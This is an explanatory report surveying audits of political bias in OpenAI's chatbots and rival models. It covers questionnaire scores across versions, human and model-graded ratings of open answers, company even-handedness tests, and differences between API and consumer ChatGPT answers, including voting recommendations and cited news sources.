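GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both rejected the assertion and its opposite on a universal basic income and on "stand your ground" gun laws. Brookings calls these answers inconsistent, but the prompt asked whether facts support the statement, and facts alone may support neither side of a question about good policy. GPT-4 also rejected both the statement that the SAT, an American university admissions test, is racially discriminatory and the statement that it is not, whereas GPT-3.5 answered that it is.

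In 2025, Brookings researchers tested seven chatbots for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* to see whether companies had adjusted them to the new politics in Washington. They used the paid version of ChatGPT, with a new chat for every question and memory switched off where possible. They gave it the PCT and Pew's typology quiz, using a prompt copied from Rozado's 2024 study. They generated three answers to each question and kept the most common one. If a chatbot refused, they repeated up to five times the instruction to choose an option.

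Brookings found that no mainstream chatbot except xAI's Grok had moved meaningfully to the right compared with Rozado's results. This is evidence against a large shift in ChatGPT, but the test could easily have missed a small one. If answers vary between runs as much as Weber and colleagues found, the difference between two three-run averages has a margin of error of about one point on the economic axis. Brookings also used one fixed phrasing and fewer runs than Rozado's scripts.

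Grok moved clearly to the right on the PCT, but Pew's quiz still classified it as an "establishment liberal", which is a reason not to rely on one quiz.

### Conflicting results for GPT-4o and GPT-5

In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They identified each model by a dated version, used several prompts and collected 4,000 answers in total. The newer models appeared less left-leaning.

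Levy Yeyati and colleagues found GPT-5.2 further left than its predecessors. On 23 January 2026 they gave the PCT to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 through the API, three times per condition and at temperature zero. They used the official English and Spanish versions and added French as a check. The French scores below come from adding their reported average French shift to the English score.

| Economic score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
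|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.77 | −1.86 | −3.65 |
| Spanish | −1.72 | −2.15 | −3.34 |
| French | −0.52 | −2.53 | −3.75 |

When tested in English, the three models moved right and then left by a larger amount, but in Spanish and French they moved steadily left. Most of the difference comes from GPT-3.5, whose score varied far more between languages than the other models' scores did. On the social axis, each newer model was more libertarian than the one before in all three languages.

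These averages pool six personas, only one of them neutral, so they don't isolate the models' default answers. The other five come from Argentine politics and range from supporters of the Kirchners to supporters of Javier Milei's libertarian movement. In English, the variance of the economic score across personas was 10 for GPT-3.5, 54 for GPT-4o and 29 for GPT-5.2. A model's average can change because it impersonates partisans more vividly, even if its default answers stay the same.

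Levy Yeyati and colleagues also called the models by undated names such as gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI can redirect to a newer snapshot, so they probably tested a different version of GPT-3.5 than Weber and colleagues did. Aksoy and colleagues' design is the better guide to the default position because they fixed the versions and tested assigned roles separately.

Even so, the move to the right is not well established for the GPT-5 family. Törnberg and Schimmel gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 identical prompts and found that their PCT scores were almost the same. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than its earlier models, but it scored open-ended answers on its own scale, so the figure can't settle a disagreement about PCT scores.

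As of early December 2026, the newest OpenAI model in a published political audit appears to be GPT-6 Luna, which Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested in their framing experiments. On 22 September, OpenAI added information about Luna to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the kind of safety document it publishes with a new model.

Other recent audits cover GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models treat matched topics from the left and the right alike. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for the evenness of its rhetoric, as judged by GPT-5.5 itself. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested how models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, react to politicians' social media posts. Most favoured posts by Democrats and opposed posts by Republicans. These audits use other measures, so their results can't extend the PCT comparisons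 between versions, in which the newest model is GPT-5.2.

### Daily and weekly tracking

Maxim Lott, an American television producer, runs TrackingAI, a website that gives the PCT to many chatbots every day. Its notes include the full prompt, which tells the chatbot to choose one of the four options and encourages it to add two to five sentences of justification. Lott chose this wording after searching for one that every chatbot would answer. The notes don't mention whether the questions go through the API or the consumer websites.

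Daily testing can show when a score changed, and averaging the runs removes much of the noise. If single runs vary as much as GPT-4's did in tests by Weber and colleagues, an average of 30 daily runs has a margin of error of about 0.15 points on the economic axis.

The site's weak point is how it scores refusals. If a chatbot refuses a question ten times, the site records the refusal but scores the question with the most recent answer it has, which may come from an older version of the model. If a new version of ChatGPT refused half of the questions, half of the answers behind its score would come from the previous version, and the chart would make ChatGPT look more stable than it was.

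For 36 weeks, Nogueira and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions a week based on real regulatory changes (*Changing Tunes*, 2026). The answers were generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. They also became more hedged, which may explain part of the drift, since qualifying a left-leaning answer brings it closer to the centre.

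Some changes in a model's answers do not coincide with a release. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen and colleagues asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions over more than 100 days and found sudden shifts and irregular variation in the answers. Vasilyev (2026) writes in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* that some of the shifts matched known updates and others remain unexplained.

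### What can pass for a change of version

Vasilyev's experiment shows how such a step can arise. Twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked the consumer versions of Claude, Gemini and Mistral's chatbot, but not ChatGPT, to rate 40 actions by American presidents from −5 to +5. The ratings shifted three times when something changed behind the interface.

Mistral moved the account to a new system, which was visible to the user mainly as a renamed option. The average strength of the chatbot's ratings then fell from 3.2 to 2.5 points, and its stated confidence dropped by about a point on a five-point scale. Claude Opus 5 gave much more neutral ratings on five days within one week and then returned to normal, with no sign of the change in the interface or in what it reported about itself. Every chatbot still ranked the four administrations in the same order, but the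 changes were large enough that an auditor who tested on two dates could mistake them for a new model.

In a similar episode, Brookings found that ChatGPT refused to write a poem about Donald Trump in mid-April 2023 but wrote one about Joe Biden. In early May, it wrote the Trump poem too. OpenAI may have changed the model, a filter or the system prompt in those weeks, or the refusal may have been partly random. Outsiders can't check whether the system prompt changed, because it is hidden. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, so Vasilyev could look it up and saw no documented change during the experiment.

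Even a precise model name does not always identify the version tested. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the comparison scores for older models come from their latest versions and may differ from the scores OpenAI published at launch. The GPT-6 Astra card also warns that policies, graders and datasets change, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different cards directly. The same warning would apply to political scores. The GPT-5.5 card's tables on extremism, hate and harassment measure prohibited content, not political lean.

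A change in refusal rate can also look like a change in political position. In the 2025 tests by Brookings, Claude Sonnet 4 regularly answered the quiz questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often under the same prompt. In a hypothetical example, an old model gives six left-wing and four right-wing answers to ten statements. If left counts as −1 and right as +1, its average is −0.2. Its successor refuses three of the statements that the old model answered from the left and answers the other seven the same way. If the auditor drops the refusals, the new average is +0.14, and the model seems to have moved from left to right even though none of its remaining answers changed.

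### A design that isolates the model

To measure the effect of a new version, an auditor should test the old and new snapshots through the API on the same days, with the same system prompt, statements, answer options and settings. The auditor should run each combination repeatedly, report how many statements each version answered, and compare positions on the statements that both answered. Aksoy and colleagues recommend dated versions, several prompts and a statistical test of the drift.

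The set of prompts has to be identical because the comparison works best within each prompt. If C(old, s) and C(new, s) are the average scores of the two versions under prompt s, and there are n prompts, the estimated shift is

D = (1/n) · Σ [C(new, s) − C(old, s)]

These invented economic scores show why this helps:

| Prompt | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6.0 | −5.0 | +1.0 |
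| B | −4.0 | −3.5 | +0.5 |
| C | −5.0 | −4.0 | +1.0 |
| D | −3.0 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| E | −7.0 | −6.0 | +1.0 |

The average shift is 0.9 points to the right. If two auditors had each tested one version with their own five prompts and got these scores, the standard error of the shift would be about 1.0, too large to distinguish the shift from chance. With matched prompts, the standard error is 0.1 because the large differences between prompts cancel out. If the new version moved right under some prompts and left under others, as GPT-4o did relative to GPT-3.5 across languages, the finding would be that the shift depends on the prompt.

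The auditor also has to run the tests while both versions are available. Timoneda compared conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026 with the same conversations with Grok 4.3 from July, but xAI has since withdrawn Grok 3, so nobody can ask it new questions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another American think tank, argues for daily or weekly monitoring because researchers usually can't recover what a chatbot would have answered in the past. An archive helps only with questions that somebody asked at the time.

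Testing snapshots through the API would miss changes that OpenAI makes only to the consumer product. Auditors also have to keep sending the same prompts to the ChatGPT website to detect those changes.

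## Ratings of ChatGPT's open answers to political questions

Instead of using a questionnaire, some auditors ask chatbots ordinary political questions or request a piece of writing, then judge the text. The model doesn't have to choose from fixed answers, but someone has to decide when a paragraph is slanted, and the auditors chose different judges and definitions. Their results for OpenAI's models range from almost no bias to one-sided arguments in four out of five answers.

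### Americans as judges

In 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They had Americans compare the answers in pairs, without naming the models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people made 18 judgements each, for a total of 180,126.

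The questions covered school vouchers, gun control, tariffs, birthright citizenship and similar disputes. One was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from Alibaba answered that it should, partly because an execution rules out a second chance, and raters saw this answer as left-leaning. A system prompt set the length and reading level of the answers. Users of the ChatGPT website can't replace OpenAI's system prompt, so the answers presumably came through APIs.

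As Grimmer explains in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, raters said which of the two answers was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of any bias. The researchers averaged these judgements into a score, where a negative number means a slant towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and raters saw a Democratic slant on 27 topics and none on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and raters saw a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and none on 21.

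The model that scored −0.17 leaned the same way on 27 topics, even though raters may have seen a Democratic slant in fewer than half of their judgements. For example, suppose each judgement counts as −1 for a Democratic slant, 0 for none and +1 for a Republican one. If 37% of the judgements of a model are −1, 20% are +1 and the rest are 0, its score is −0.17.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times as strong as that of Google's, and that the models from Elon Musk's xAI came second. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. This agreement between the parties is the study's best evidence, because a slant that only Republicans noticed could have reflected their own views more than the models' answers.

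Hall (2025) reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that the researchers repeated the test with the major models available by late summer 2025. This time, raters placed xAI's Grok furthest to the left and found every major model except Gemini noticeably left-leaning.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to be neutral, and the answers then contained more words such as "complex", "balance" and "sides". Raters, especially Republicans, found these answers less slanted and also rated them as better. The change in wording points to a weakness in using perception to measure slant, because a model might seem more neutral if it merely added "this is a complex issue" to the same argument.

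Readers can also mistake a factual statement for political slant, as Hall acknowledges. The researchers reduced this risk by choosing questions on which people can agree about the facts but still disagree about values. This works better for the death penalty than for tariffs, because much of the dispute over tariffs is about their effects on prices and jobs.

OpenAI responded that users can customise ChatGPT and that its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, includes an instruction to take an objective point of view. The researchers replied that they had measured how the models' default answers look to users, whatever the company intended. But they measured those answers under their own system prompt, which ChatGPT's users never have.

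### Thirty words for an answer

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reused these questions for a *Washington Post* test of six models. The test accessed the models through APIs and used a system prompt that limited answers to 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. The prompt also prohibited mentioning its details, writing in the first person and giving "the essay" a title. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had used the same prompt but allowed longer answers.

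A reporter read each answer and marked the phrases that supported a left-leaning or a right-leaning position. An answer could count as left only, right only or both. This definition of slant ignores tone and emphasis, so an answer with one sentence for each position counts as balanced even if the conclusion favours one side.

GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. It favoured abolishing the electoral college, raising taxes on the wealthy and adopting single-payer healthcare. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the left-only shares of the other models:

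| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gab, a right-wing social media site, advertises its model Arya as built on conservative principles, so a company's stated politics doesn't reliably predict these results.

OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. In the statement Schaul quotes, it did not explain what it tried, which matters because a rerun on the ChatGPT website, without the word limit, would be a different test. Google also could not reproduce the few one-sided answers from Gemini. Anthropic objected to the format. Its spokesperson said the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context when it discusses politics.

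Random variation is unlikely to explain the 80%. The *Post* asked each question five times and had one of OpenAI's openly available models classify the replies. The classifier agreed with the reporter in 98% of cases, and the shares of left- and right-leaning arguments stayed fairly stable. But all five repetitions used the same system prompt, so they can't measure the prompt's effect.

Thirty words are enough to present two sides. This example uses 25: "Supporters say the death penalty deters murder and gives victims' families justice. Opponents say it risks executing innocent people and costs more than life imprisonment." Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit, so the limit can't be the only reason GPT-5.5 did not.

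The length limit could still be a large part of the reason one model's answers seem more one-sided than another's. If a model usually gives a short recommendation followed by a long paragraph on what the other side would say, the limit may remove the paragraph and leave only the recommendation. A model that usually opens with "supporters say" and "opponents say" would lose detail but keep both sides. At full length, the two models' answers might be equally balanced.

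Other parts of the prompt may have had the same effect. The ban on the first person makes it awkward for a model to reply that it has no political opinions, which is how OpenAI's models had most often declined to answer in the forced-choice experiments. The word "essay" may also suggest a text that argues for a position.

The 2025 study suggests that the length limit isn't the only cause, since raters found OpenAI's models the most slanted even when answers could be longer. The results for DeepSeek don't match, though. Raters in the 2025 study found its models statistically indistinguishable from neutral on average, but DeepSeek came second for one-sidedness in the *Post*'s test. Any of the newer model, the different scoring or the shorter limit could explain the difference.

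The choice of questions also affects the percentages. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Models that argued only against conquest counted as left-leaning, although many conservatives would have answered the same way. Only Gemini offered an argument for it. The Decoder adds that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights.

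This objection matters more for some models than for others. If six of the 30 questions were unsuitable and both GPT-5.5 and Claude gave left-only answers to all six, removing them would lower GPT-5.5's left-only share from 80% to 75% and Claude's from 43% to 29%.

The *Post*'s test is good evidence that GPT-5.5 usually gives the left-leaning argument when its answer is limited to 30 words and nobody asks for balance. But few users set such a limit, and the ChatGPT website adds OpenAI's own instructions, so the test is weak evidence that four out of five political answers on the website are one-sided.

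### Companies test how models treat both sides

The questions in these two tests did not clearly reveal the asker's politics. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test that varies the slant of the question. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics taken from American party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five prompts: liberal charged, liberal neutral, neutral, conservative neutral and conservative charged. On immigration, the conservative charged prompt begins "Our country is being invaded", and the liberal charged prompt asks why the country funds "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum.

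OpenAI's definition of bias has five parts:

- **User invalidation:** dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes.
- **User escalation:** repeating and amplifying the political slant of the prompt.
- **Personal political expression:** presenting a political opinion as the model's own.
- **Asymmetric coverage:** stressing one side where several legitimate views exist and the user did not ask for only one.
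- **Political refusals:** declining a political request without a valid reason.

GPT-5 thinking graded each response from 0 to 1, following detailed instructions. OpenAI had refined these instructions using reference answers written to show the objectivity it wanted. OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The two GPT-5 models, instant and thinking, scored about 30% lower than the earlier models. Even the reference answers scored above zero, so a model can't be expected to reach zero.

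Neutral and slightly slanted prompts produced little or no bias, and charged ones produced a moderate amount. The most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation. Charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones. This may be because the five prompts on a topic are different questions. In the immigration example, the charged liberal prompt is about why the government does something, and the charged conservative one is about why it doesn't use the military. These questions call for different answers even without the emotive language.

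The overall score also doesn't measure political direction. A model that amplified the anger of liberals and conservatives equally would score badly, although it favoured neither. The 30% improvement therefore can't show whether GPT-5 moved left or right. OpenAI built the evaluation for training as well as testing, so its models could improve more on this test than elsewhere.

OpenAI doesn't state whether the 500 prompts went through the ChatGPT product or the API, or which system prompt the models had. It describes the answers as ChatGPT's, and Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) also reports that the researchers prompted ChatGPT. Only the estimate that under 0.01% of responses are biased certainly covers the product, because OpenAI reached it by applying the same method to a sample of real traffic. That estimate must depend on a cut-off between biased and unbiased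 responses, since even the reference answers don't score zero, but OpenAI doesn't give one.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) described a test of equal treatment that uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair are requests for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay, a funny story or a summary of supporting research, but for opposite political positions. A model would fail if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

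Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of responses, judging whether A was better, B was better or both were similarly helpful. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* counts a pair as even-handed if the grader gives the last option a probability above 50%.

| Model | Even-handed pairs | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | None |
| Grok 4 | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Anthropic's |
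| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Meta's |

GPT-5's score of 89% means that it treated about 150 of the 1,350 pairs unequally, compared with about 80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The published score doesn't show which side received the better response in those pairs, so it doesn't measure left-wing slant.

The differences in the last column make the scores harder to compare. Anthropic included system prompts where they were publicly available, and it had recently added instructions on even-handedness to Claude's. It says such prompts can make an appreciable difference. Its test therefore compared a Claude close to the consumer product with a GPT-5 that lacked ChatGPT's instructions and ran in a low reasoning mode. Gemini scored highest without a system prompt, so a model can do well without one, but GPT-5's 89% is still not a score for ChatGPT.

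Anthropic also measured how often the models acknowledged opposing perspectives and how often they refused to answer. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing perspectives most often, in 46% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 35%. Refusals were rare, ranging from almost none for Grok 4 to 9% for Llama 4.

Both companies used their own models as graders. Hall objects that a model may not recognise a bias it shares, and that the public is unlikely to trust companies that grade their own models. In Hall's research with Westwood and Grimmer, models often rated political slant differently from Americans. A model could write a more neutral answer when asked but still fail to judge slant as readers did.

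Anthropic checked its grader against others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness in 92% of a sample, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed in 85%. These figures look better than they are, because most pairs are even-handed and two graders who nearly always said so would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

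Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as graders. The two agreed 92% of the time, which implies that they would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance, so they achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over chance.

The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, also applied the definition of even-handedness differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of responses as even-handed when one only said the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked, while Claude rejected such pairs. The graders differed most on the results for Llama 4. Using a rival's model as a second grader partly answers the complaint about self-grading, but it can't reveal a bias that both models share.

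### Writing requests that don't specify a side

People also ask ChatGPT for a blog post or speech on a political subject without saying what it should argue. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested such requests with prompts based on real conversations. They collected 1.77 million opening prompts from five sets of chats, including chats with ChatGPT, and used GPT-4 to find the political ones and, among those, the requests for writing help.

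From these they took 212 issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and kept the users' spelling mistakes. Each issue came in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for example "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad". The full set has 2,490,576 prompts. In the experiments, the researchers used 1,000 of the templates and collected five responses to each prompt, so every model wrote 5,000 texts on each version of an issue.

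The only OpenAI model in the 2025 version was GPT-4o-mini, which the researchers queried through the API in late 2024. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, classified each text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals. Its labels often mixed up "only" and "mostly" but almost never marked support as opposition.

Röttger and colleagues define issue bias as a consistent stance across many different requests. In response to neutral requests, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's texts had the same stance label on 180 of the 212 issues. That label was positive for 67 issues, negative for 44 and neutral or ambivalent for 69. The texts were nearly always neutral on the ethics of abortion but usually favoured gender-inclusive language and lower carbon emissions.

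Many of these stances are harmless or desirable. The set includes 25 issues, such as murder, domestic violence and white supremacy, on which few people would want a balanced essay. Some of the neutral versions are also not very neutral. Most people approve of "helping the homeless" and "environmental sustainability" in principle, so asking for an essay about them is close to asking for praise. Not all of the 111 positive or negative stances are therefore political biases.

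For a partisan comparison, the researchers matched 20 issues with answers from visitors to iSideWith, the quiz site that earlier auditors had used. They placed both voters and models on a scale from −1 to +1:

Position = share in favour − share against

On 17 of the 20 issues, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. The average distance was about 0.3 to Democrats and 0.8 to Republicans. On ten issues, the models were more extreme than either party's voters. For example, Democrats were almost evenly divided on the death penalty (−0.04), while the models scored about −0.5. The voters were volunteers, not a representative sample, and 20 issues are few, but the gap between the two average distances is large. The journal version of *IssueBench* (Röttger et al., 2026) reports the same partisan pattern in ten models.

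GPT-4o-mini usually followed instructions to take a side. When asked for positive texts, it wrote mostly positive ones on 167 of the 212 issues, and when asked for negative texts, it wrote mostly negative ones on 197. It was less likely to comply when told to argue against its default stance. It also often mentioned the other side's arguments when asked for only one side.

In the conversations behind IssueBench, about 32,100 of the 1.77 million prompts, or 1.8%, were political. If the same share applied to ChatGPT, OpenAI's estimate that fewer than 0.01% of all responses in real traffic show political bias would mean that fewer than about 0.6% of responses to political prompts do. This conversion is rough, since the chats come from several chatbots and the researchers discarded prompts in other languages. Still, the rarity of political questions can't alone explain the low estimate, which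 also depends on what OpenAI's grader counts as bias.

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, tried to avoid dependence on any single definition. The report, which the Manhattan Institute published, combines four measures for 20 chat models:

- **Vocabulary:** whether a model's texts use phrases typical of Democrats in Congress, such as "gun violence", or of Republicans, such as "illegal immigrants".
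- **Policy advice:** whether its recommendations on 27 topics are left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- **Sentiment:** whether it writes more positively about left-wing or right-wing public figures, of whom there are 290.
- **Questionnaires:** its average results on the PCT and two similar tests.

The first three use open answers. The requests were worded neutrally. For example, models were asked to discuss how the United States could refine its policies on a topic, or to give the most important facts about a politician. Each model wrote 810 policy recommendations and 4,350 texts about public figures. Rozado varied the temperature, a setting that the ChatGPT website doesn't offer, so the OpenAI models presumably answered through the API. GPT-4o-mini rated the policy recommendations and the sentiment of the texts about public figures.

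For vocabulary, Rozado used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two bodies of text use a set of phrases in the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ:

Lean = JSD(model, Democrats) − JSD(model, Republicans)

Every chat model had a negative result, which means its phrasing was closer to that of Democrats than Republicans. Rozado checked the method on a million articles from 48 news outlets, and its results correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' politics. However, Rozado notes that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget".

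The sentiment measure has a similar problem. If a politician has a criminal conviction, an accurate summary of the most important facts will sound negative and lower the average for that politician's party. Rozado's four measures have different weaknesses, so finding that chat models lean left on all four is more convincing than finding it on any one.

To combine the measures, Rozado expressed each model's result x as a number of standard deviations σ from the average μ of the models:

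Z = (x − μ) / σ

The final score is the mean of the four Z-scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranked 10th, GPT-4 Turbo 15th and GPT-4o 17th among the 20 chat models, where 1st is the least biased. A Z-score shows how a model compares with the others in the sample but not how far it is from neutral. Rozado acknowledges that a different combination of methods could produce a different ranking.

### Perceived slant, one-sided argument and unequal treatment

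Rankings from four of the audits show how much depends on the measure and the model version.

| Audit | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado, place among 20 models, 1 = least biased | GPT-4o: 17th | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 19th | Grok beta: 2nd |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, first round, perceived slant by company | Strongest | Weakest | Second strongest |
| Anthropic, even-handed pairs | GPT-5: 89% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Grok 4: 96% |
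| Schaul, left-only answers | GPT-5.5: 80% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7% | Grok 4.3: 40% |

OpenAI's models do comparatively badly in every row. Google's are nearly last in Rozado's ranking but first in the others, probably in part because Gemini changed between versions. Grok's results are harder to explain that way, because Grok 4 treated opposing requests equally in 96% of Anthropic's pairs only months after American readers had judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models.

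These results are compatible because the audits measure different quantities. Perceived slant is a reader's impression of an answer. One-sided argument is the absence of the other side's case. Unequal treatment is a difference in how well a model serves users who want opposite things, and it can only appear when an auditor compares two requests. Three invented chatbots show how the quantities can separate:

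| Invented chatbot | Readers see a slant | Answers give one side only | Opposite requests get unequal help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a left-wing opinion when asked a question, but writes equally good essays for either side | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lists both sides' arguments when asked a question, but writes weaker essays for conservatives | No | No | Yes |
| Lists both sides' arguments, but makes the left's sound more convincing | Probably | No | No |

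The shares of left-only answers, 89% for GPT-5 and 80% for GPT-5.5, would both fit a chatbot like the first. Neither audit tested both versions, so the two may also behave differently.

OpenAI's score also differs because it adds up faults that have no particular political direction. Its researchers told Axios that the public probably perceives more bias than they have found. One would expect such a gap if readers judge the politics of an answer while the grader also gives credit for not refusing, not insulting the user and not inflaming the conversation.

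Auditors sometimes disagree about which behaviour is better. If a user requests an essay in favour of nuclear power and the model adds a paragraph on radioactive waste, Anthropic's test counts the paragraph as an opposing perspective and therefore a sign of balance. Röttger and colleagues would call it a mild distortion because the user did not ask for it.

The choice between these measures depends on what the chatbot is used for. A one-sided answer could most harm someone who asks ChatGPT whether to support a wealth tax, while a speechwriter who already has a position could be harmed more by unequal help. To measure how much the audits' results differ because of their definitions, researchers would have to apply the definitions to the same model snapshot under the same system prompt and have people check the automated grading.

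## The same questions through the API and through consumer ChatGPT

Most recent audits of OpenAI's models have used the API, while most people use the ChatGPT website or app. Researchers can measure how much the interface affects the results with a paired interface audit, in which they send identical questions through both at about the same time, score the replies in the same way and compare them. Comparing the early PCT scores for the website and the API doesn't isolate this effect, because the auditors also used different prompts and scoring rules.

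The paired tests on political subjects cover voting recommendations, news sources and refusals, not positions on a left-right scale. The best-controlled comparisons are on other subjects, such as general knowledge and health advice.

### Voting recommendations

The API and consumer ChatGPT differed most when researchers asked whom to vote for. On 21 October 2026, the research group Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, through their APIs, to name one candidate in each of 479 American races for Congress and state governor. 林 (2026) describes the method and recalculates the main figures from Convovo's published data in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, an article for a Taiwanese news site.

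The prompt named the race but not the candidates or their parties, and it told the model not to hedge, evade or present both sides without deciding. The models could search the web. Convovo's program looked for a refusal or a name at the start of each reply, and people judged the unclear cases. Each model gave 1,437 answers, three for each race.

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
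| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |

Among answers that picked a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97.4% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 91.7% of the time. These percentages exclude refusals, which made up more than a fifth of GPT's answers and more than a quarter of Grok's. Counting every refusal as a pick for the other party would not reverse either result. GPT, with 313 refusals, would still have picked Democrats 76% of the time.

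The 97% shows how consistent GPT's preference was, not how strong it was. Although the candidates change, nearly every race offers the same choice between a Democrat and a Republican, and the prompt demanded a decision. Even a slight preference for one party could therefore produce the same choice in almost every race.

Convovo also recorded that the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the same question. 林 does not say how many attempts were made in the apps, so the comparison is much less thorough than the API test. Still, the 97% figure does not describe what ChatGPT tells voters.

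The apps' refusals are harder to explain. They could come from OpenAI's hidden instructions, a filter, a different model or different search settings. In a follow-up through the API, Convovo switched off search and listed the candidates with their parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in only 43. Because the follow-up changed two things at once, it doesn't show which one caused Grok's refusals. But Grok almost stopped recommending candidates even though the questions still went through the API, so an app could also refuse without a special political filter.

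A model used through an API may also receive input that the auditor didn't send. Convovo added no system prompt, but every request to Grok contained about 1,240 extra tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), which the researchers could neither see nor remove. That is roughly 900 words if the tokens were ordinary English text.

A larger test of the consumer product is consistent with the refusals that Convovo recorded. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports on 160 ChatGPT users in five states who asked it about the midterm elections from their own accounts between 31 October and 3 November. Two AI judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote (0.3%). Through the API, GPT-6.1 Sol had picked a major-party candidate in 77% of its answers.

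These two figures are not directly comparable because the projects asked different questions. Convovo also required the model to give a name, which could account for much of the gap, given how strongly forced choice affected GPT-3.5's answers in Röttger and colleagues' tests. The preliminary figure of 0.3% is better evidence of what voters get when they ask ChatGPT for advice than of how answers differ between the API and consumer ChatGPT.

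Companies may also cite the difference between the API and the consumer product when an audit goes badly for them. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports for NPR on a test of seven chatbots that a nonprofit commissioned. About a third of Claude's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the API. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the website. Such an objection is reasonable in principle, but checking whether it applies requires running the same questions both ways.

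### Which newspapers ChatGPT cites

When ChatGPT searches the web, its choice of sources affects which facts and arguments the user reads. Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues, in *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, compared the sources that ChatGPT cited on its website and through the API. They collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions in German-speaking countries over five weeks. Some prompts were ordinary requests for news, while others asked for a diverse range of sources. The Decoder lists the main differences:

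| | Website | API |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations to welt.de and bild.de | about 13% | 2% |
| Rank of welt.de among sources | 1st | 61st |
| Rank of bild.de among sources | 5th | 158th |
| Share of public broadcasters | 34.6% | 12.2% |
| Overlap with the leading German news outlets | 45.5% | 27.3% |

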